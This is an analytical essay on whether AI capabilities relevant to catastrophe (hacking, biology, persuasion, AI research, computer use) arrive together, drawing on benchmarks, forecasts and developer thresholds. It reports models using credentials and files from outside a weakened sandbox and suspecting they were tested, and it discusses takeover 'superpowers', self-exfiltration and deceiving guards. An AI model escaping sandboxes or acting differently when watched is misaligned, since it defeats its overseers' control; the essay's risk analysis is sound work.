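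OSWorld 2.0 also requires abilities that its predecessor barely tested. XLANG Lab found that models failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work. They rarely failed because they could not operate a program. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and fixing mistakes. Almost any long project requires these abilities, so the 90% score on the original OSWorld is not good evidence that a system could carry one out.

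AI systems matched people on two-minute computer-use tasks in early 2026. By September 2026, no published result showed an AI system fully completing 50% of tasks that take a skilled person around an hour and a half. The date when computer use counts as having arrived therefore depends on what the route to catastrophe requires.

### Forecasts that require several skills at once

Another kind of evidence comes from forecasting questions that count as answered only when one system meets several conditions. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" will be announced. A system has to:

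- pass a demanding version of the Turing test, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person;
- do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages;
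- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system must also do all four, so a collection of specialised programs would not qualify. Under the rules, as quoted in notes by Matuschak, such a system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while playing.

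Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026, even though the mathematics condition is far easier than the competitions that models now do well in. Forecasters have disagreed about which condition will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that it will be the Turing test, because that is the only condition in which a person actively tries to expose the system. Toner describes the same obstacle for AI systems with adversaries. A participant in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, on the betting site Manifold, instead named *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

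When that Manifold market opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. By July 2026 the median had moved almost three years later, to 23 August 2028, although models had improved greatly in the meantime. The forecast had to move somewhat once the first date passed without a qualifying system, but general progress had evidently not led to systems meeting the remaining conditions as quickly as forecasters once expected.

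The remaining conditions may be unmet because nobody has tried to meet them, rather than because the skills are hard. A developer has little commercial reason to teach a language model a video game from 1984 under these exact rules, or to organise a formal Turing test. If that is the reason, the delay could end soon after someone tries.

The median for the whole question also doesn't show when forecasters expect each condition to be met. If the four skills were independent and equally likely to arrive by August 2028, each would need an 84% chance of arriving by then for a 50% chance of having all four. If they were certain to arrive together, each would need only a 50% chance. Forecasters could therefore agree on the overall date while disagreeing about how closely the skills are linked.

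Metaculus has a more demanding question about the first "general AI system", and its conditions include a physical assembly task. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032, about four years after the median for the weaker question. Physical work may account for only part of the difference, because other conditions are also stricter.

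## Whether the capabilities relevant to catastrophe move together

Most of the evidence for a general factor comes from tests of mathematics, coding, science and language. The gating argument concerns other skills, such as attacking computer systems, helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, persuading people and doing AI research. There is less public evidence on these skills, partly because AI companies run many of the tests themselves and publish only some of the results.

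### Dangerous knowledge

The most direct correlations date from 2024, when *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues) examined whether tests of AI safety were measuring general capability. The paper computed the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then correlated the models' scores on that component with their safety results. One of the safety tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge in three fields.

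The rank correlation with general capability was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues report these as negative because they reverse the scores so that higher means safer.) Their general-capability component accounts for 71% of the variance in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical ordinary benchmark correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. Hazardous knowledge was therefore about as closely tied to general capability as ordinary academic subjects were.

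Model size could explain much of this, since the smallest model had only half a billion parameters. The amount of computation used in training correlated with the biology score at 0.91, slightly more than general capability did. Among base models, training compute and general capability correlated at 0.965, and Ren and colleagues describe the relation among chat models as similarly strong. If it was also 0.965, the correlation between biology and general capability at a fixed amount of compute would be

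(0.875 − 0.911 × 0.965) / √[(1 − 0.911²)(1 − 0.965²)],

which is about −0.04. But if the unknown figure was 0.90, the answer would be 0.31, so these data can't show whether any connection remains between models of the same size.

The same study found a different pattern for behaviour. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and somewhat less likely to resist prompts designed to get round their safety training. Developers can also change behaviour without reducing capability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the more capable Mythos 5.2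 in 3.1%. The improvement may be smaller in real use, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Still, a high correlation for dangerous knowledge can't be used to predict whether a model will have a goal, the first of Vermeer's four requirements.

### Cyber offence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill with time horizons, as METR does for software, but uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raised the implied growth from 2.8 times to 5.9 times a year.

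Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached eight hours around August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison may overstate how far Mythos Preview beat the trend, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time.

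The ECI, by contrast, rose at close to its earlier rate. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's newer model at 167 in "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026). That is about 16 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14 or 15.

This contrast does not show that cyber skill has decoupled from general capability. AISI compared cyber skill with its own past, and even perfectly correlated skills can improve at different speeds. If cyber skill had decoupled, a new model would be much better at hacking than an older model with the same ECI. Checking this would require AISI's horizons and ECI scores for the same models.

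If both of AISI's estimates were right for their periods, the rise in ECI that accompanied each doubling of the cyber horizon fell from 10 points to about 6. That would be some evidence that the relation had changed. But the estimates are based on few models, and leaving out a single one can move the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The trend in software engineering, a closely related skill, was very similar. AISI calculates from METR's data that the software time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. Progress in cyber offence had sped up, but it was not clearly improving faster than ordinary programming. Mythos Preview is near the limit of what either set of tasks can measure, so neither can give a good estimate of how far it advanced.

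General capability may also have accelerated more than the ECI of released models suggests. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some of the jump in cyber skill at Anthropic could be part of this broader acceleration.

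AISI's method understates what the models can do because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text). Without the limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. On the other hand, its tasks are self-contained exercises. In longer tests on simulated company networks, a later version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. Those networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them.

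Comparing one release with the next shows more closely whether the skills move together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 was at least as good on every cyber test in the document, about the same in biology, and equal or slightly better in AI research. However, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign.

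Mythos 5.2, released in November, did better than Opus 5.5 on nearly every test Anthropic ran. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic calls the two models roughly equal on its other cyber tests. General capability can therefore rise in one release without much change in most measures of a dangerous skill, although these two models came out only seven weeks apart.

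### Persuasion as a test case

Researchers have separated the effect of a model's size on its persuasiveness from the effects of how developers train and prompt it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about political issues with one of 19 models. They measured how far a persuasive conversation moved people's agreement with a statement, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a control group.

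| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, for companies' finished models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 points |

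The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their later training, and the newer one moved opinions 3.5 points more. On the study's trend, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute. Among models that their developers had trained in different ways, size had no reliable effect. Grok-3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o but moved opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o.

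A small model could also catch up with a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to choose among them. The Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, which used around 50 times as much training compute.

These results favour the contingent explanation of the general factor, in which a skill improves mainly when someone works on it. But compute is only a rough measure of general capability, which later training can also raise. The newer GPT-4o may have been better at many things besides persuasion. The study shows that size is a poor guide to how persuasive a finished model is, but it doesn't show that persuasion is independent of general capability.

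*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. AI systems moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In a test with real money, AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1 per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

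The AI systems' advantage came from speed and volume. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, they did as well as the coached debaters, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

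Persuading strangers by text may therefore require only a low level of capability. A model needs to be fluent, fast and able to supply many facts, and language models met those requirements well before 2026. In the 2025 study, the newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while the debaters in the 2026 study moved them by 8.3 points before being coached. The two studies used different issues, but the comparison suggests that AI may have passed skilled humans at this task by March 2025.

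AI could take much longer to reach a more demanding threshold. When the researchers surveyed participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study and had no particular reason to distrust the other side. Keeping someone's cooperation for months, or deceiving someone whose job is to detect deception, is a different skill.

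### Biology

Written tests and laboratory work give very different impressions of how much AI can help with biology. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting, according to research cited in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The study randomly assigned novices working in a physical laboratory to use language models or rely on the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

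Each figure represents only a few people, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. It does show that access to a model with expert-level test scores did not make most novices competent in the laboratory. The researchers note that benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or whether a beginner can get expert advice from a model and apply it. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

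AISI's results are less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These findings are compatible with the trial, because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out, and the success of some novices doesn't show that AI made them more likely to succeed.

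Even among experts, different parts of the work improve at different rates. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of tests in which teams had 16 hours to work on a biology or chemistry project with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

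The high correlation that Ren and colleagues found for biology therefore applies only to what models know. It is little help in predicting when a model will be able to judge which ideas would work, or when a novice will be able to use the model's advice in a laboratory.

### AI research

Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is the best recent evidence on this skill. METR studied that use for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. With the central estimate of 1.9, this implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

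Employees who used the most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have overestimated the benefit, but a large gain on some tasks is compatible with a small gain overall. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go 1.7 times as fast.

AI capabilities are uneven within the job of training models, as they are across benchmarks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR nevertheless saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in AI development from continuing over the next year.

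Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI is usually strongest. The results also come from one company, so they don't show how research skill correlates with general capability across models.

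### The thresholds that developers have declared

AI companies define levels of dangerous capability in advance and decide whether each new model has reached them. These decisions show roughly the order in which dangerous capabilities arrived.

| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats a model as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treats a model as High in cyber |
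| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Places GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cyber |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Places Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Keeps Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 and does not declare its AI research threshold crossed |

At OpenAI, biology reached High about seven months before cyber, but cyber went from High to Critical in the next seven months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has rated Critical, so no earlier model had reached that level in biology, even though biology had been rated High for nearly 14 months. The September entries for Anthropic record its judgement of two models, and earlier ones may already have been at CB-1.

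Each company defines its levels by a particular kind of harm, so the levels are not on a common scale. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber requires a model to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. CB-2 requires a model to do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-1 is about how much a model helps a person, unlike the cyber level, which is about what it can do alone. There is no reason to think that moving up one level on the cyber scale takes as much general capability as moving up one level on the CB scale.

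The dates also depend on how much proof a company requires. OpenAI's "GPT-5.3-Codex System Card" (February 2026) describes the model's High rating for cyber as a precaution. OpenAI could not confidently rule out the capability, so the date may be earlier than the capability's real arrival. Astra's rating took several weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentioned preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical, and OpenAI made the decision on 1 September after further tests.

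Companies also have a reason to delay declaring that a model has reached a higher level, since that can require expensive safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Declared dates could therefore be too early or too late, and the size of the error may differ between skills.

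Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research leave a lot of room for judgement. In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The estimate of 1.7 from METR's figures is just below that level, but METR's interval for the total acceleration implies a range of about 1.4 to 2.4 for AI's contribution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

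The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes revised thresholds for AI research and new biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework that month. A future model could therefore cross a threshold that has the same name as an earlier one but a different definition.

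## What this means for the last required skill as a barrier

The reassurance offered by the gating argument depends mainly on how far apart the required skill levels are. In two invented cases, a route to catastrophe needs five skills whose required levels average 180 on an index of general capability that rises 15 points a year.

| | Levels close together | Levels spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Required levels | 176, 178, 180, 182, 184 | 165, 170, 175, 180, 210 |
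| Time from first arrival to last | 6 months | 3 years |
| Delay of the last skill behind the average | 3 months | 2 years |
| Time with only the last skill missing | 7 weeks | 2 years |

If the levels lie close together and the arrival correlation, ρ, is high, all five skills arrive within months of each other, even if nobody can predict the year. One release could cross several thresholds. A model that raises the index from 175 to 181 has three skills that its predecessor lacked. Such close arrivals would leave little time to notice that a system had four of the five skills, and less to prepare for the fifth.

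If the levels are spread out, the last skill remains a barrier for two years. Systems with four of the five skills would be in use during that time, and some would probably cause smaller harms that people could learn from.

Those partial systems could still be very dangerous if people used them. The blog post *On Jaggedness* (2026) describes work in which people and AI systems each do the tasks they are better at. A group that can already run its own laboratory and power supply does not have to wait for AI to learn how. A long delay before AI gains the last required skill therefore protects mainly against AI acting alone.

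### What would tell the two cases apart

The most direct test would be to measure the required levels. Researchers would have to agree on a threshold for each dangerous skill, test models with known index scores, and find the score at which models cross each threshold. If the required levels are close, several of these scores would be within a few points of each other.

If a skill improves even though no developer trained for it, that also suggests a shared ability, and so a high ρ. Another test is whether a release that beats the trend in one skill, such as hacking, beats it in the others too, which should happen often if ρ is high.

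The simplest evidence of whether the skill levels are close or spread out is how long the fifth skill takes to arrive after the fourth. Suppose a forecaster considers the two cases equally likely, and thinks a wait of more than a year has a 10% chance if the levels are close and an 80% chance if they are spread out. If a year passes without the fifth skill, the forecaster's probability that the levels are spread out should rise from 50% to 89%. But if the levels are close, the fifth skill will probably arrive before anyone can draw a conclusion, so this test is of little use to people who have to decide early.

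The skills measured so far seem to arrive fairly close together, except for physical work. Computer use trailed software by roughly one and a half to two and a half years, and OpenAI rated its models' biology and hacking capabilities as High seven months apart, while robots still failed at most household tasks in early 2026. Whether the last required skill arrives long after the others may therefore depend on whether the route really needs physical work.

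Someone planning harm can also look for a plan that avoids the skill AI is weak at. *On Jaggedness* predicts that companies will design new sequences of tasks in which AI does well at every step, and a harmful plan could be redesigned in the same way. If a different plan replaced the skill that requires 210 with one that requires 190, the period when only one skill is missing would shrink from two years to eight months.

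### Whether an uneven system is safer

Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complex plan across many fields by itself. It would need people to make up for its weaknesses, so it would probably receive more human oversight. It therefore arguably poses a lower risk of autonomous loss of control than a system with evenly developed abilities.

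They give more weight to the floor, the general level of ability that a model's particular strengths rise above. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rising and smoother floor may be a sign that a model is becoming able to execute complex plans. They also expect dangerous strengths to become more likely as the floor rises.

The claim about lower risk is a hypothesis, and Morris and colleagues call for research to test it. They also warn that a model with superhuman skill in coding or science but little grasp of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Unevenness could therefore reduce the risk of a system escaping control while increasing the risk of accidents and misuse.

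Their jaggedness index cannot determine whether the last required skill is a barrier for a particular model. Suppose that, on three required skills, one model matches the average person and another is 1, 3 and 3 standard deviations better. The second model is more jagged, with an index of 0.94 compared with 0, but it is better at all three skills and closer to any threshold. The gating argument depends on how far the weakest required skill is from its threshold.

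Watching only the weakest skill misses how far the others have advanced. *On Jaggedness* calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator, because by the time an uneven system matches people at its worst task, it will be far beyond them at most others. In the spread-out case, the other four skills are 30 to 45 points past their required levels when the fifth reaches its own. Faster progress would shorten the wait but would not reduce that excess.

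### Whether one strong skill can supply the others

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that a weakness would last. *Superintelligence 8*, notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises his argument that although AI systems may have very different skill profiles, a few narrow skills can produce many others. For example, a system excellent at AI research might build the social skills it lacked.

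Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. He also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first using its strengths to acquire other abilities. According to *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, he thinks different forms of superintelligence have different direct reach but the same indirect reach.

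If he is right, the date to watch is when AI gains the first skill that can produce the rest. Self-improvement is the obvious candidate, but a commenter in *Superintelligence 8 Cognitive Superpowers*, the LessWrong copy of the discussion, points out that other skills might also work. A system that was very good at manipulating people could persuade human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at hacking or business could pay them. Such systems might obtain physical maintenance in the same way.

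The argument leaves open how long the conversion takes. If an AI researcher needs two years to produce a competent robot, the last skill still arrives two years late. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a deeper objection. It finds three conceptions of intelligence in *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A system that improves itself gets better at everything if intelligence is one quantity, but if it is a collection of abilities, someone has to show that improving one improves the others.

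The training experiments described earlier at least partly support the second conception, since specialised skills improved much more with direct training. But Bostrom could still be right, because a system that could do AI research might organise that training itself. Whether it succeeded would depend on the obstacles Toner lists, such as results that are hard to check and a need for physical practice.

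### Why the effects might be slow anyway

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to affect the world gradually, even if its capabilities advance quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it, so there are many opportunities to intervene. They do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design.

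They regard capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. In the subtitle of one of their essays, listed on their site *AI as Normal Technology*, they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. So in their view, other barriers would remain after AI gained the last required skill.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is more convincing for economic change than for catastrophe. A hospital that wants to use AI has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators, but an attacker does not. An AI system that could copy itself out of its developer's computers would not have to wait for customers either. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures, disputes both the claim that adoption will be slow and the claim that AI progress has strict "speed limits".

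Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the 2026 experiment, AI raised three times as much in donations as professional canvassers, which is some evidence against this prediction, although giving away part of £1 is a small sacrifice.

### If AI research arrives early

The main reason to doubt a long delay is that AI research may be one of the first required skills that AI systems acquire, and it may then speed up progress on the rest. Doubling the pace of progress would cut a two-year gap to one year.

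Evidence from 2026 suggests that some acceleration has begun, though its size is uncertain. The ECI of released models has stayed close to its earlier trend, and Anthropic's own measures in September showed no sustained doubling due to AI. But METR later estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, which would shrink a two-year gap to about 13 months (range 9 to 16). When METR includes other companies' models, its estimate falls to 1.4 times, and the gap would be 17 months.

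Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
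- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI, which they call the hardest to measure;
- the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which they put at 6.5.

The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point adds 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since its coding agent appeared in early 2025. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, produces a roughly fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make 9% too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

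Feedback below the 15% threshold can still shorten the delay substantially. In the same model, if staff and computing power keep growing as before, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − 6.5ε), where ε is the extra research effort per point. The next table assumes a pace of 15 points a year without feedback.

| Extra research effort per ECI point | Eventual pace | Time to close a 30-point gap |
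|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points a year | 2 years |
| 5% | 22 points a year | 16 months |
| 9% | 36 points a year | 10 months |
| 12% | 68 points a year | 5 months |
| More than about 15% | Keeps rising | Keeps falling |

These are long-run figures that leave out shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, but they show that a two-year delay could shrink by more than half without any runaway process.

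A steady index would not prove that the delay was safe, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, improvements can begin to compound before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast without compounding.

### Whether faster research would reach the last skill

An acceleration might not help every skill equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially where a computer can check the results. Software and mathematics might then advance very quickly while less predictable work improves slowly.

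Suppose half of a two-year gap goes to building robots and collecting data from them, which faster AI research cannot speed up. Doubling the speed of everything else shortens the gap to 18 months, and a tenfold speedup shortens it only to about 13. Spending more on robots might help more.

Progress could also come in short bursts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts cost the same, making one free halves the total cost and so doubles efficiency. At 6.5 points per unit of the logarithm, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. Closing a 30-point gap would require efficiency and computing power together to grow about 100-fold. Morris and colleagues similarly note that the benefit to AI research depends on whether a model's strengths match the bottlenecks.

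Forecasters have generally thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Tripling the pace would shorten a two-year gap to eight months. The survey predates most of the evidence of acceleration described here, so these probabilities may now be too low.

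### Combining models with different weaknesses

Several models with different weaknesses may together reach a threshold that none of them can reach alone. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured how much combining models could improve scores. They gave 21 models ten attempts at every question in 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine and other subjects. They then estimated the score of an ideal selector that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Because a model can do well in ten attempts by luck, they corrected the estimate downwards.

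The ideal selector made 54% fewer errors, on average, than the best single model on each benchmark. When every model could attempt each question ten times and a perfect judge picked out any correct answer, the reduction was 82%.

The gains look smaller when expressed as scores. The average rose from 82.4% for the best single models to 88.8% with ideal selection, and to 95.2% with ten attempts and a judge. The 54% figure is an average of 16 separate reductions, and some of the largest come from tests that models had almost solved. On a set of C++ exercises, for example, the score rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, which removes 86% of the errors.

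The smallest reduction in failure rate, 14%, was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands and the score rose from 40.8% to 49.0%. Fowler and colleagues used one model throughout each task, so switching models partway through might do better.

If Terminal-Bench has a slope between those of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21), the ECI formula implies that ideal selection adds the equivalent of roughly two to four index points, or one to three months of progress at 15 points a year. Ten attempts by every model, with a perfect judge, raised the score to 74.2%, equivalent to roughly 5 to 14 months of progress, but also raised the cost per task from about $2.60 to $123.

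No real selector or judge is perfect. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025), which studies combinations of up to 71 models, also assumes ideal selection. In programming, running the code can often show which answer works. Someone trying to deceive a guard has no such check, and a failed attempt may alert the guard. Most of the team behind *The Capability Frontier* also work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models.

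Combining models helps only if they fail at different tasks. If three models can each do 20% of the tasks in a set, together they can do 49% if their successes are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed at the same ones. Every system still lacks the last skill, so the models are likely to fail at the same tasks. Combining them could therefore speed up the arrival of the earlier skills more than that of the last.

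If a plan needs a single system with all five skills, rather than the best system for each, the delay will be longer unless separate models can work together well enough to act as one.

### Why there may be no single date of arrival

Suppose safeguards take 18 months to build and work on them begins when the fourth skill arrives. With a gap of 30 points and steady progress, the safeguards are ready six months before the last skill arrives. If the pace doubles, they are six months late. In the spread-out case, starting when the second skill arrives would allow eight more months at the steady pace. At the doubled pace it would allow four more, and the safeguards would still be late.

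AI also crosses the last threshold gradually, so the threshold does not sharply divide safety from catastrophe. On Epoch AI's curves, success on a skill with a slope of 0.21 takes about 11 months to rise from 20% to 80% at the steady pace, and on one with a slope of 0.08 it takes more than two years. During that time, an attempt that depends on the weak skill is less likely to succeed, but it still can.

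*On Jaggedness* calculates the chance of completing a sequence by multiplying the chances of success at each step. A system that succeeds 95% of the time at each of four steps and 20% of the time at the fifth has a 16% chance of completing all five. Four independent attempts at the whole sequence would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since defenders would react to the first, but the fifth step is a reliable barrier only if the chance of success there is close to zero.

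A system that crosses the last threshold could still fail. With an 80% chance of success at each of the five steps, it would complete the whole route only 33% of the time, and it might still lack equipment or access. Forecasting the chance of completing the whole route at different dates would be more useful than forecasting a single date for the last skill. That would require success rates for every step under realistic conditions, and developers publish few of these for dangerous skills.
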